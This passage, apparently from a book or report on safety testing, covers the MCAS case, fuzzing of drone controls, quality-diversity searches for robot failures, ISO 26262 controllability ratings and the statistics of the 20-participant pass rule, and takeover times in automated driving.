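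The engineers had also considered the faulty sensor. Notes from a June 2016 meeting record that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to a bad reading, and that MCAS would be "small in comparison". So some people at Boeing knew about the symptoms that the hazard tests left out, but took them as a reason not to redesign MCAS. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than one. After the Lion Air crash, Indonesian investigators tested repeated activations in a simulator. If the pilot did nothing to counter MCAS, the column became too heavy to move after two activations.

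After that crash, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that MCAS did not depend on a single component, because the trained pilot was part of the system. Most pilots had not known that MCAS existed, since Boeing had removed it from their manual with the FAA's approval. If a design relies on the pilot as a backup, its developers need as much evidence about the pilot's response as about any other component, and that evidence should come from pilots who know only what airline crews will know.

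### More situations than people can test

Simulating the real cause makes the test of one fault realistic, but there are many faults, and each can occur in many circumstances. Suppose that testers want to vary six factors in a driving study: the weather, the traffic, the type of fault, the driver's speed, the warning and what the driver is doing when it comes. With four levels of each, the number of combinations is

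4⁶ = 4,096

If 30 participants each face five events, the study has 150 trials. Even if every trial uses a different combination, the study covers only 150 of the 4,096 combinations, or 3.7%. Each of those is tested on only one person, so a good result may just mean that the driver was unusually alert. Participants will also expect trouble after their first event. If the testers count only first events, they have 30 trials and cover at most 0.7% of the combinations.

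Although 150 trials cover only a small percentage of the possible situations, they can catch any failure that depends on three or fewer of the six factors, as long as the participant who encounters those conditions responds typically. Any three factors have 4³ = 64 combinations of levels, and 64 carefully chosen trials can include all of these for every possible choice of three factors. Any four factors have 256 combinations, so 150 trials must miss some.

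The unwanted MCAS activations happened only when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were retracted, and the sensor that MCAS was using gave a false reading. A systematic test plan would have included this combination, but only if someone had listed faulty sensors among the factors.

Experts can shorten the list by starting from known kinds of accident. *AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator for testing assistants that warn pilots and air traffic controllers of conflicts. The example assistant uses machine learning to transcribe radio calls and spot aircraft in camera images. The simulator has six families of conflict, three around airports and three en route, and testers can vary the radio noise, visibility, traffic and geometry within each. Garib and colleagues point out that there is little data on real failures, so testers depend on experts to construct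 the scenarios. Relying on experts makes good use of a small number of pilots, but Bainbridge's warning about faults that nobody has thought of also applies.

### Fuzzing a drone's controls

A computer can run thousands of simulations if they do not need a live person. It can try combinations that no expert would think to try, and testers can keep human participants for the most interesting ones. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2023) does this for small drones. It uses fuzzing, a software testing method that gives a program large numbers of odd or malformed inputs until something breaks. In *HIFuzz*, the odd inputs are things a person might do, such as flipping the wrong switch or leaving the throttle in the wrong position.

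The researchers could learn from their own accident in spring 2023. One of their drones hit its geofence, a virtual boundary, then flew off course and climbed to 734 feet, well above the legal limit of 400 feet. Nobody had programmed what the drone should do at the geofence. The supervising pilot had also left the throttle slightly above neutral and did not realise how high the drone had gone.

HIFuzz tests at three levels. At the first, a program plays the pilot in a fully simulated flight. Testers specify the pilot's possible actions and the conditions for each, such as switching flight mode while the drone is flying itself. The software generates combinations, waits during each flight until the conditions hold, then sends the command that the pilot's handset would send. It compares the drone's path with an ideal flight's and flags crashes, large deviations and unfinished missions.

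The software next groups similar results, and the testers pick typical and unusual cases from each group for the second level. The flight is still simulated at this level, but a person holds a real handset and gets instructions from a phone app on what to do and when. The team then examines every problem and designs a fix. Only tests that pass this safety review go on to the third level, a flight with a real drone.

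The drones' onboard pilot is an AI system that moves between programmed states, such as taking off and flying to a waypoint. It can use computer vision to search for people, but the test mission was a simple flight to two waypoints and back. Even this mission had about nine million possible test configurations. Chambers and colleagues narrowed these to 160,524 by focusing on two past incidents, the geofence accident and a bad landing after a pilot took control. They ran about 700 of these, or 0.4%, at the first level. That is a smaller share than in the invented driving study, even though a computer did the flying.

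Of the 31 tests that went on to the second level, 16 revealed problems. The researchers had deliberately looked for abnormal flights, so this proportion is not a failure rate. In one test, the pilot switched to a mode that keeps the drone level but does not hold its height or position. The drone was climbing at the time and continued to 377 metres. On the switch, this mode was next to a much safer one, so a pilot could select it by pushing the switch one click too far.

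The researchers identified five weaknesses in the design, including the layout of the switches and the onboard pilot's failure to track every emergency action by the flight controller, the lower-level software that keeps the drone in the air. In one test, the onboard pilot kept issuing commands after the human pilot had sent the command to stop the motors. The team has fixed one weakness so far. Pilots used to start with the throttle down and move it to neutral during takeoff, which was easy to get wrong with several drones to watch. They can now set it to neutral before takeoff, and the change passed a field test.

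A live pilot also produced a result that the program could not, by accidentally moving the direction stick during one test. The researchers first meant to discard the result, but kept it because the drone's response revealed a new kind of deviation.

That accident also points to the main limitation of HIFuzz, which is that the app tells people which mistake to make. The tests therefore show what happens after a mistake, but not how often pilots would make it or whether they would recover without instructions. Chambers and colleagues want to let people respond freely in future tests. They have tried the method only on their own drones. Two members of the team took part in the second level, and the connection between the handset and the simulator was less realistic than they had intended.

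### Searching for different kinds of failure

Fuzzing can test mostly similar situations. An optimiser, which keeps adjusting a scenario to make the result worse, tends to end up with a person who does everything wrong, and the trouble this causes is predictable without a simulation. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, look for a varied collection of failures instead.

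They tested a robot arm under shared control. A user steers the arm towards a bottle with a joystick, while the AI system guesses which bottle the user wants and helps move the arm towards it. The AI system makes inferences and plans, but does not learn from data. In the search, a simple simulated operator replaced the user. Its path to the bottle started as a straight line with five intermediate points, each of which the search could shift sideways by up to five centimetres.

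Each scenario consisted of the positions of the bottles and these five shifts. The researchers drew up a grid with the distance between the bottles on one axis and the user's deviation from the straight line on the other. This gave 2,500 cells. Their search algorithm, MAP-Elites, fills the grid as follows:

1. Generate 100 random scenarios, simulate them, and put each in the cell that matches its distance and deviation.
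2. Pick a scenario from the grid at random, change it slightly and simulate the result.
3. Find the cell for the new scenario. Keep it if the cell is empty, or if the robot took longer to reach the bottle than in the scenario already there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total reaches 10,000 scenarios.

Each filled cell contains the worst result found for that kind of situation. With two bottles, MAP-Elites filled 63% of the grid on average, compared with 48% for random sampling and 39% for an optimiser that searched only for the worst outcome.

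Random sampling does poorly because it rarely produces an accurate user. The researchers measure deviation as

deviation = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² + d₅²)

where each *d* is the sideways shift at one point. For the deviation to be small, all five shifts must be small at once. If each is equally likely to fall anywhere between −5 and +5 centimetres, the chance of a deviation below one centimetre is the volume of a five-dimensional ball of radius 1 divided by that of a cube with sides of 10:

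(8π² / 15) / 10⁵ ≈ 0.00005

That is about one in 19,000, so a run of 10,000 random scenarios will more often than not contain no such user.

The most surprising failure involved this kind of user. When one bottle stood directly behind the other and the user steered almost perfectly towards the far one, the arm stopped at the near one and stayed there. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to the AI system's estimate of the cost of reaching a bottle, which dropped sharply once the arm was close. As the arm passed the near bottle, the system therefore assigned a high probability to that bottle being the target. Its commands towards the near bottle then cancelled out the user's commands towards the far one. When the researchers removed the drop, the arm reached the right bottle.

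The failure depended partly on the simulated operator, which pushed more gently as the arm approached its next point. The researchers acknowledge that a real person could have freed the arm by pushing harder, though this would have meant working against the machine. They also reproduced some of the failures on a real arm with a joystick. This rules out a quirk of the simulator as the cause, but it doesn't show that people would normally steer that way.

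The same method exposed a different problem in a simpler system that blends the user's commands with the robot's. If the user steers to the left of an obstacle and the robot steers to the right, the blended command can send the robot straight into it. Each path is safe by itself, so testing the user and the robot separately would have missed the collision.

### Faster searches and what they leave open

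MAP-Elites needs thousands of simulations, which is practical when each lasts up to ten seconds but slow when a task takes minutes. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) therefore train a neural network to predict how a scenario will turn out. The search runs on these predictions, and only the most promising scenarios go to the full simulator. The results become new training data that corrects the network's errors, while the robot systems under test stay unchanged.

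With the same number of full simulations, this method produced a better collection of failures than MAP-Elites in two of three comparisons, with no significant difference in the third. In the joystick task, it found failures with nearly perfect users and widely spaced objects, where MAP-Elites had found none. But it took longer overall than MAP-Elites on that task, because the simulations were so short that training the network took more time than it saved.

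Bhatt and colleagues also tested a robot that shares a workspace with a person. The two have to work on different objects, so the robot guesses which object the person will choose and goes to a different one. In one scenario, it was unsure which of three objects the person would choose. It moved towards the second because the person was more likely to want the first or the third, then had to turn back when the person reached for the second. In another scenario, the robot guessed correctly but was slow because its path took the arm close to the limits of its joints.

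The search also found errors in the simulator, such as positions that the real arm could reach but the simulated arm could not. A search for bad outcomes will find failures caused by errors like these, so testers have to check whether the machine or the simulator caused each failure. Bhatt and colleagues recreated four scenarios with a real arm and a person who copied the simulated movements. They did not run a study in which people could act freely, because the failures are so rare that such a study would have needed very many participants.

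This rarity makes the findings hard to turn into a measure of safety. The overall chance of failure is

P(failure) = Σ P(situation) × P(failure, given that situation)

added up over all situations. A search finds situations in which the last term is high, but says nothing about how often they occur. One failure may happen daily and another never, and they can sit side by side in the grid. Designers can use either to improve the machine, but to estimate the risk they need data on how people actually behave. An empty or harmless-looking cell is weak reassurance too, since the search may simply have missed a failure there. The choice of axes matters as well. Fontaine and Nikolaidis had not made the alignment of the bottles one of theirs, and suggest adding it now that they know it matters.

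### Foreseeable misuse

People also use machines in ways their designers did not intend. The car industry's standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken, and it requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (Patel, Jung and Cakir, 2025) shows how to turn this requirement into a simulator test.

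The researchers begin with the standard's prompts about how a driver's thinking can go wrong. The driver may misperceive the situation (false recognition) or perceive it correctly and choose the wrong action (misjudgement). They combine these errors with road conditions and ask what harm could follow. In their example, a car is driving itself on a two-lane motorway in clear weather and light traffic. It changes lanes to overtake, but the lane markings are missing, so it issues a takeover request with a sound and a message on the display. A driver who trusts the car too much may respond late, or take over and steer too little, and either error could let the car leave its lane.

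The simulator is a gaming steering wheel and pedals connected to commercial driving software, and the driver takes control by pressing a button on the wheel. If the driver does not respond, the simulated car is meant to stay in its lane and stop at the side of the road. Patel and colleagues do not describe any learning in the system that drives the car.

Their work demonstrates a procedure, but they say they have not yet evaluated the display or how drivers interact with the car. The work therefore provides no evidence about how often drivers would misuse such a system or whether the warnings would prevent misuse. The simulator also doesn't move, so drivers cannot feel the car drifting or turning.

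The example also defines misuse too broadly. A Level 3 car allows its driver to attend to other things, so a driver who needs a while to take over may be using it exactly as intended. Calling the delay misuse shifts responsibility from the design to the driver, much as Boeing's assumptions shifted it to pilots. A clearer case would be a driver who falls asleep because the car has never before required a takeover. To test for that, researchers would have to give participants a long, uneventful drive and leave them free to misuse the car. Telling participants to close their eyes would show how the car responds to a sleeping driver, but not whether its design encourages people to sleep.

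## Controllability and how many people must pass

When Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", it was relying on pilots to correct the fault, and the rating allowed a design with a single sensor. Similarly, car makers may build equipment to less demanding requirements if nearly all drivers can cope with a fault. The car industry uses the term "controllability" for how likely people are to cope.

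ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hazards caused by faulty electronics, treats controllability as an estimate of the probability that someone can gain enough control of a hazardous event to avoid a specific harm (ISO, 2018). That person is usually the driver, but can be someone else, such as a bus passenger who grabs a handrail when the door opens while the bus is moving. The estimate assumes the driver is not tired, has a licence and obeys the law, but it should allow for common bad habits such as tailgating.

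### How the class changes the equipment

Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries likely to kill). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 to C3. Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the strictest. The last column below gives the ASIL for a fault with the highest severity and exposure.

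| Class | People who can avoid the harm | ASIL at S3 and E4 |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | None |
| C1 | More than 99% | B |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3 | Less than 90% | D |

The percentages come from an annex that offers guidance rather than requirements, and they refer to "average drivers or other traffic participants".

The full table of levels is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. The standard sets no ASIL if the total is below 7 or any class number is zero. A fault that moves from C3 to C1 therefore drops two levels. The level determines how rigorously the company must develop and check the hardware and software. At level D, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one in 100 million hours of operation.

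Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, analysed a generic system that keeps a car in its lane using sensors and a control algorithm. The study was done on paper for the US road safety regulator, without participants. If the system cuts out unexpectedly in a Level 2 car, the hazard is ASIL B or the stricter ASIL D, depending only on whether the driver is paying attention (B) or not (D). If the system instead steers too hard and takes the car out of its lane, the hazard is ASIL D even with an attentive driver.

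Becker and colleagues point out that a hazard of the highest severity can still receive an ASIL of only A, or none, because it is rare or easy to control. Controllability also differs from usability. Drivers may find a lane-centring system pleasant and easy to use but be unable to correct it if it swerves towards oncoming traffic, while a clumsy system may fail so gently that every driver can control it.

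Companies usually assign these ratings at a desk. *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* (Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid, 2020) describes a process of large spreadsheets and "energetic discussions about probable driver controllability". The standard requires companies to validate their assumptions about what drivers will do once the system is in the vehicle. They can do this by putting drivers in a simulator or on a test track and producing the fault.

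### Twenty out of twenty

Under the usual pass rule for such a test, 20 participants face the fault and all 20 must meet the criterion for success. ISO accepts this as evidence for class C2. The rule comes from RESPONSE 3, a European project that published a voluntary Code of Practice for driver assistance systems in 2006. TRL, a British transport research organisation, describes the code as a way to develop systems that drivers can fully control and to avoid later liability claims and recalls.

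To see what the result proves, imagine a design that only 85% of drivers can control. If 20 randomly chosen drivers each face the fault once, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.039

A design this poor would therefore pass about one test in 26, and a worse one would pass less often. Testers who accept a 5% risk of being misled can conclude from 20 successes that the true rate is at least 85%. ISO's 95% confidence means that a design with a true rate of 85% would pass at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular design has a 95% chance of being good enough.

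For any success rate *p*, the testers need enough people to make *pⁿ* no larger than 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(p), rounded up

This gives 19 people for 85%, 29 for 90%, 299 for 99% and 2,995 for 99.9%. As a rule of thumb, the number is three divided by the failure rate, so showing that a system is ten times safer takes about ten times as many people.

Nineteen people would have been enough for 85%. The code's figure of 20 came from practical testing experience. The larger problem is that C2 begins at 90%, for which the test would need 29 people. A design just short of 90% belongs in C3, but it would pass the 20-person test about one time in eight and could then have its ASIL lowered.

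For C1, ISO acknowledges that a test may need too many people to be feasible and allows companies to rely on expert judgement instead. Companies can therefore assign C1, the class that lowers the requirements most, without testing any ordinary drivers.

### When somebody fails

If one participant fails, the testers have to count two ways of being misled. A poor design could produce no failures or exactly one, and the probability of either is

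pⁿ + n × pⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − p)

At 85%, this is 5.5% for 29 people and 4.8% for 30, so a single failure raises the minimum from 19 to 30. Forster, Naujoks and Keinath (2021), in *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces*, calculated the minimum for other rates and numbers of failures:

| Success rate to show | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
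| 85% | 19 | 30 | 40 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Forster and colleagues at BMW advise against testing 20 people and adding ten more if one fails, because testers should fix the sample size and the permitted failures in advance. The extra chance to pass raises the risk of accepting a design that only 85% of people can control from 3.9% to 6.6%. Repeating the whole test raises the risk further. A company that tests such a design five times, with new participants each time, has an 18% chance of at least one perfect result.

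The small test also fails many good designs, which gives companies a reason to try again. A design that 95% of drivers can control gets 20 successes out of 20 only 36% of the time. Forster and colleagues suggest a sample of 59, which can include up to four failures and still support a claim that 85% of drivers can control the design. The same 95% design would pass that test 83% of the time. Passing the larger test supports no stronger claim about safety, but a good design is much less likely to fail because of one confused participant.

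US guidelines on distraction by in-car displays require 21 of 24 participants to meet the limits on glances away from the road. That is 88% of the sample, but Forster and colleagues estimate that it supports a pass rate of only about 70% among drivers in general.

### Twenty results or twenty people

The calculation treats the 20 results as independent. The code asks for 20 "valid data sets", and a team short of participants might try to get them by having five people drive four times each. Suppose that 15% of drivers always fail and the rest always succeed. Five drivers would then produce 20 successes whenever none of them belonged to the 15%, which has a probability of

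0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44

The risk of being misled has risen from 4% to 44%. Real drivers are less consistent than this, but they differ in skill, and after the first fault they expect another. Results can also depend on each other if participants talk in the waiting room or if a staff member gives everyone the same hint.

The result also depends on which participants count as "valid". Some drop out with simulator sickness, and others misunderstand the instructions. Suppose two people in a group of 22 respond late. If testers exclude them for misunderstanding, the result is 20 out of 20. If testers count them as failures, the result only supports a claim that the success rate is at least about 74%. A misunderstanding may be evidence against the design, since buyers can misunderstand a car too. Testers should therefore write the exclusion rules before they see any results.

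### Who the participants are

The 20 participants also have to resemble the people who will drive the car. Suppose that 80% of drivers are under 70 and have a 97% chance of coping with a fault, while the others have a 60% chance. (These figures are invented.) The overall rate is

0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.896

which puts the fault in C3. If the testers recruit only people under 70, the design has a 54% chance of passing. With 16 younger and four older participants, the chance falls to 8%.

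Testers can learn little about each group even from a sample with the right proportions. If the four older drivers all succeed, the testers can conclude only that the success rate for older drivers is above 47%. A group that makes up 5% of drivers, such as people with a particular disability, will be missing from 36% of random samples of 20.

Even with a perfectly representative sample, every member of that 5% group could fail and the fault could still qualify as C2, because the other 95% of drivers can control it. A company that wants to know whether the car is safe for older or disabled drivers has to test enough of them to judge each group separately. ISO 26262 does not cover special equipment designed for drivers with disabilities, but many disabled people drive ordinary cars.

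Skill is harder to sample than age. ISO acknowledges that driving experience, hand-eye coordination and cultural background can all affect controllability. Experience with the system also matters, because drivers can become complacent as they get used to it, and a test with 20 new users would miss this effect.

Company staff are convenient participants because they are nearby and can keep a prototype secret. But they may know how the system works, have driven similar cars, or want the project to succeed. The NRC excludes members of the design organisation from its control-room tests for similar reasons. Car makers could still use staff in early trials, because if people who know the system cannot control the fault, customers are unlikely to do better. Success among staff is much weaker evidence that customers could control it.

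### One scenario and one definition of success

The 20 successes apply only to the scenario that the participants faced. Drivers who can correct a steering fault on a dry, straight road may not manage it on a wet bend, so each scenario needs its own 20 results. This penalises companies that test thoroughly, because they are more likely to see a failure than a company that tests one easy scenario. If a design has a 99% success rate in each of ten scenarios, and the results are independent, it has only a 13% chance of getting 20 out of 20 in all of them.

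Dividing driving into narrow scenarios can also distort the ASIL. A wet bend at night with a lorry alongside is rare, so its exposure rating is low. A company could divide all dangerous driving into such cases and give each a low rating. ISO warns against this and recommends grouping similar situations.

Testers must also define success before the test begins. Forster and colleagues count a safe takeover after a request as controllable, and a collision with a stationary object or a crash barrier as uncontrollable. Many results fall between these, such as when a driver stays on the road but drifts halfway into the next lane. Whether that causes a crash depends on the traffic. Because ISO lets companies make assumptions about how other road users will act, a test can succeed merely because the simulated car behind brakes promptly.

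Forster and colleagues use an earlier study of takeover requests to illustrate how the result depends on the criterion. Their criterion is that drivers must have their hands on the wheel within seven seconds. All the participants met it when the request included a sound, but a substantial share failed when it was only visual. This criterion is clear, but a driver can have both hands on the wheel and still not know where the danger is.

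The problem is worse when a design has to meet several criteria. Forster and colleagues suggest treating each criterion as a separate test. With 45 participants and five criteria, a design can then pass even if two people fail each one. If these are all different people, ten of the 45 have failed at least one criterion. That may be acceptable for five separate questions about a display, but it would be a poor way to assess a takeover, because the driver has to notice the request, understand it and steer correctly.

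### The case for a coarse test

Practitioners can reply that the test was never meant to be strong evidence on its own. The code says only that 20 data sets "can supply a basic indication of validity". Companies also analyse hazards, consult experts and test the equipment, and they use the participants to check for serious mistakes. The rule works well for this purpose, because a fault that half of drivers cannot control would pass about once in a million tests, and one that 30% cannot control would pass less than once in 1,000.

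Controllability is a conditional probability, because the driver has to act only when the equipment fails. A rate of 90% means that about one driver in ten would not cope with a failure, not that one drive in ten ends in a crash. If dangerous failures are rare enough, the overall risk is small even though some drivers would not cope. It would make little sense to require 2,995 participants to test a fault that most cars may never have.

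This defends the test well as a filter, but less well when a company uses the result to move a fault from C3 to C2. The company is then relaxing the requirements on the equipment because it takes the success rate to be in a particular range, when the test shows only that the rate is probably not terrible. Expert judgement may fill the gap, but the experts' estimate then needs its own evidence. ISO tells engineers to choose the stricter class when they have reasonable doubt, and a perfect score from 20 people leaves plenty of doubt about whether the true rate is 88% or 92%.

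### Automated driving

The argument from rare faults also works less well for Level 3 cars. A takeover request at the edge of a system's abilities is a normal event that may happen every week. If 100,000 cars each issue one request a week and 1% of drivers handle it badly, that is 1,000 bad takeovers a week, even though a 99% success rate is at the border of the best tested class. Unless something has malfunctioned, such requests fall under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262, but Monkhouse and colleagues note that the 2019 version of the ISO 21448 guidance suggested the same risk scales as ISO 26262.

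Monkhouse and colleagues trace those scales to British guidelines from the 1990s, which assumed that the driver was part of the control loop and aware of the situation. The examples in ISO's current edition partly correct for this assumption. They put highly automated functions in C3 if the driver is not in the loop, so the company cannot use the driver's help to lower the risk rating. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in the standard on rating automated vehicles, and chose C3 for Levels 4 and 5. They also rated the main hazards at Level 3 as ASIL D, since a warning may not give the driver enough time to respond. ISO has marked the current edition, from 2018, for revision.

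The European L3Pilot project wrote a newer code for Level 3 and 4 cars, mainly for motorways and parking. *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) consists of 155 questions that developers should consider, and "no" can be an acceptable answer. The controllability questions set no pass rate, and a company can approve a system based on tests with customers, expert assessments or both. Forster and colleagues report that other recent frameworks for automated vehicles have kept the 20-of-20 rule.

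The newer code is stricter in other respects. Developers should consider whether an older driver, or one with motion sickness or an acute medical condition, could control a failure. They should recruit a representative sample and check whether other road users can cope with the car's behaviour. After the car goes on sale, they should keep checking whether drivers are losing skills or misusing the system. Cao and colleagues also recommend that a Level 3 car have a way to reach a safe state if the driver does not respond to a takeover request, though this may not help a driver who takes over and steers the wrong way.

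## Takeover time and takeover quality

A driver can respond to a takeover request within a second and still steer into a car in the next lane. Testers therefore have to measure both how fast and how well people take over.

The time budget runs from the takeover request to the hazard. At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres every second, so a budget of seven seconds gives the driver

27.8 × 7 ≈ 194 metres

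of road. Takeover time is the part of the budget that passes before the driver resumes control. The driver has only the rest, which some researchers call the takeover buffer, to brake or steer around the hazard.

### When the clock stops

ISO defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, describes two interpretations of when that interval ends. Some researchers end it when the driver is physically ready, for example with hands back on the wheel, and others at the driver's first conscious input to the controls. The review uses the second definition because getting the hands back into place is largely a reflex and takes about the same time in different situations.

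Sensors cannot detect whether an input is conscious, so researchers usually infer that it is when the driver turns the wheel by more than two degrees or moves the brake pedal by more than 10%. This criterion counts a startled driver's jerk of the wheel but misses a driver who looks up, sees a clear road and holds the wheel steady. Other laboratories use different thresholds, so they could report different times for the same takeover.

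Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, separately timed when drivers looked at the road, when they pressed the button that enabled the manual controls, and when they first steered or braked deliberately. Drivers who had been more alert before the takeover request were quicker to look up and press the button. The time to the first deliberate input depended more on "spare capacity", which is how capable drivers felt minus how demanding they found the task. Drivers gave both ratings after each takeover, so a bad takeover may have lowered their spare capacity score. Still, the difference suggests that pressing the button quickly is poor evidence that a driver is ready to steer.

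Control takes longer still to become stable. In two simulator experiments, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus found that steering and speed took eight to ten seconds to settle, and that heart rate and skin conductance took longer (*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, 2024). Some of the unsteadiness may just come from swerving around an obstacle. But if the time budget is seven seconds, the car will usually reach the hazard before the driver's control has settled.

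### The TU Delft experiment

The three separate timings come from a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) appears to analyse the same experiment, which is typical of research on takeovers.

The 57 participants sat in a stationary simulator while the simulated car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h. They watched a blue box change position and pressed a button when it returned to an earlier position. In the hardest version of this memory task, they had to remember where the box had been two steps before. After 30 to 60 seconds, when the car was seven seconds from reaching a collision that blocked the lane, it beeped three times and displayed a message asking the participant to take over. The participant then had to change lanes, pass the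 obstruction, move back and return control to the car. Everyone did this nine times, once for each combination of three versions of the memory task and three traffic densities.

The takeover request always came at a preset distance from the obstruction. The experiment therefore tested how drivers respond to a warning, but not whether an AI system can detect its limits in time to give one.

Liang and colleagues report no crashes. In denser traffic, participants braked harder, steered more sharply and had a shorter minimum time to collision (the gap to the obstacle divided by the closing speed). They also felt less satisfied and more at risk. A harder memory task shortened the minimum time to collision and made the takeover feel riskier, but had no significant effect on how hard participants braked or steered. Participants generally wanted more than seven seconds to take over.

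Drivers who had five or six seconds left after taking over did best, and Liang and colleagues suggest that a buffer of this length may be optimal. But every driver had the same seven-second time budget, so those with five or six seconds left were the ones who took over within one or two. The experiment therefore cannot show whether slower responders would do equally well if the car warned them earlier.

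The lack of crashes is also less reassuring because Liang and colleagues left 47 of the 513 takeovers out of their analysis of performance. They dropped 31 because of incomplete questionnaires or faulty equipment. In the other 16, the participant either took control before the request or forgot to press the button that enabled the manual controls. Someone who forgets the button has failed to take over, and in a real car with this design, turning the wheel would have no effect. Excluding such cases makes sense in a study of reaction times but would be a serious mistake in a safety test.

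### Where the 2.72-second average comes from

The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues reports that mean takeover times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and average 2.72 seconds. It cites these figures from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Nearly all of the studies used driving simulators, so they are mainly evidence about drivers rather than particular AI systems.

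The review describes the data as 520 "takeover cases", which is misleading because each figure is the average for a group of participants in one experimental condition. Individual times vary more widely. A group that averages 2.72 seconds may include someone who took seven. The slowest group, which averaged 19.79 seconds, also had little reason to hurry because its members took over during a 60-second countdown, so its average is a poor measure of how quickly they could have responded.

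Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages to separate the influences on takeover time. The first row of the table describes a common situation in the experiments, in which a car at Level 3 or above gives an audible request, a collision is at most eight seconds away, and the driver is doing a hands-free visual task with no other traffic to consider. Each later row changes one condition.

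| Condition changed | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Task on a handheld device | 2.71 s |
| No sound in the request | 2.66 s |
| Vibration added to the request | 1.80 s |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

Urgency has the largest effect on takeover time. When no collision is foreseeable or it is at least 15 seconds away, urgency is low, and drivers take longer because they have time to check the mirrors or adjust their seating position first. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a driver's ability to take over quickly from the motivation to do so. In one experiment listed in the 2026 review, drivers with time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds took an average of 2.1, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.1 seconds, respectively. A longer takeover time can thus be a sign of a better design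 if drivers use the extra time to look around.

Distraction delays takeover most when the driver is holding something. In experiments that directly compared handheld devices with hands-free visual tasks, the devices added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time and the visual tasks added 0.29. Mentally demanding tasks had no significant effect of their own. But holding something does not explain every delay. In a Wizard-of-Oz experiment on a test track, *Non-driving related tasks’ effects on takeover and manual driving behavior* (2022), people took longer to take over after watching a film, or after reading a text and typing a summary, than after playing Tetris.

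Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to takeover requests with sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, a large difference, although each comparison rests on five or fewer studies. A driver looking at a phone can easily miss a visual message. Telling drivers where the hazard is did not make them faster, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it might still help them choose the right response.

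Practice also speeds people up. Participants were about a second faster the second time they took over, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Most of the studies tested the same participants in several conditions. In the TU Delft experiment, people practised for ten minutes and then faced nine requests, each within a minute of the car starting to drive itself. Such experiments probably underestimate how long a driver would need after months without a takeover request.

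### One driver in fifty

An average of under three seconds seems to fit comfortably within a budget of seven. To see why it may not, suppose that takeover times have a median of 2.5 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution. This means that the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, while the times themselves have a long tail of slow responses. If the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.5, the mean is

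2.5 × e^(0.5² / 2) ≈ 2.8 seconds

and the share of takeovers that last more than seven seconds is

1 − Φ(ln(7 / 2.5) / 0.5) = 1 − Φ(2.06) ≈ 0.02

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The average driver has more than four seconds to spare, but one in 50 has not taken over when the car reaches the hazard.

Some of the other 49 are also too late, because they still need time to avoid it. If changing lanes takes two seconds, they must take over within five, and about 8% of drivers do not. These percentages depend heavily on the spread:

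| Standard deviation of the logarithms | Mean | Over 5 seconds | Over 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.7 s | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 s | 8.3% | 2.0% |
| 0.6 | 3.0 s | 12.4% | 4.3% |

The three means differ by only 0.3 seconds, but the share of drivers who exceed the budget increases more than eightfold. Two designs with nearly the same average takeover time can therefore differ greatly in safety.

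A spread of 0.5 is realistic. In 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, Zhang and colleagues calculated a mean of about 1.123 times the median. For a log-normal distribution, this ratio implies a standard deviation of 0.48. The curve may still not fit the slowest drivers, because a driver who has fallen asleep differs from one reading a message in more than response speed. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to estimate crash likelihood or to set a safe time budget.

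Experiments can also miss the slowest drivers. A participant who never responds has no takeover time, so the reported mean excludes them. In the example, excluding everyone who takes more than seven seconds removes every driver who failed to take over in time, but lowers the mean by only about 0.1 seconds. About two in three tests of 20 people would include nobody this slow.

Liang and colleagues report that Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten seconds to take over. With that budget, the share who are late falls to about 0.3%. Reducing it to one in 10,000 would require 16 seconds' warning, so at 100 km/h the car would have to recognise the hazard almost 450 metres away. The real benefit of a longer budget would probably be smaller, because people take longer when they have more time.

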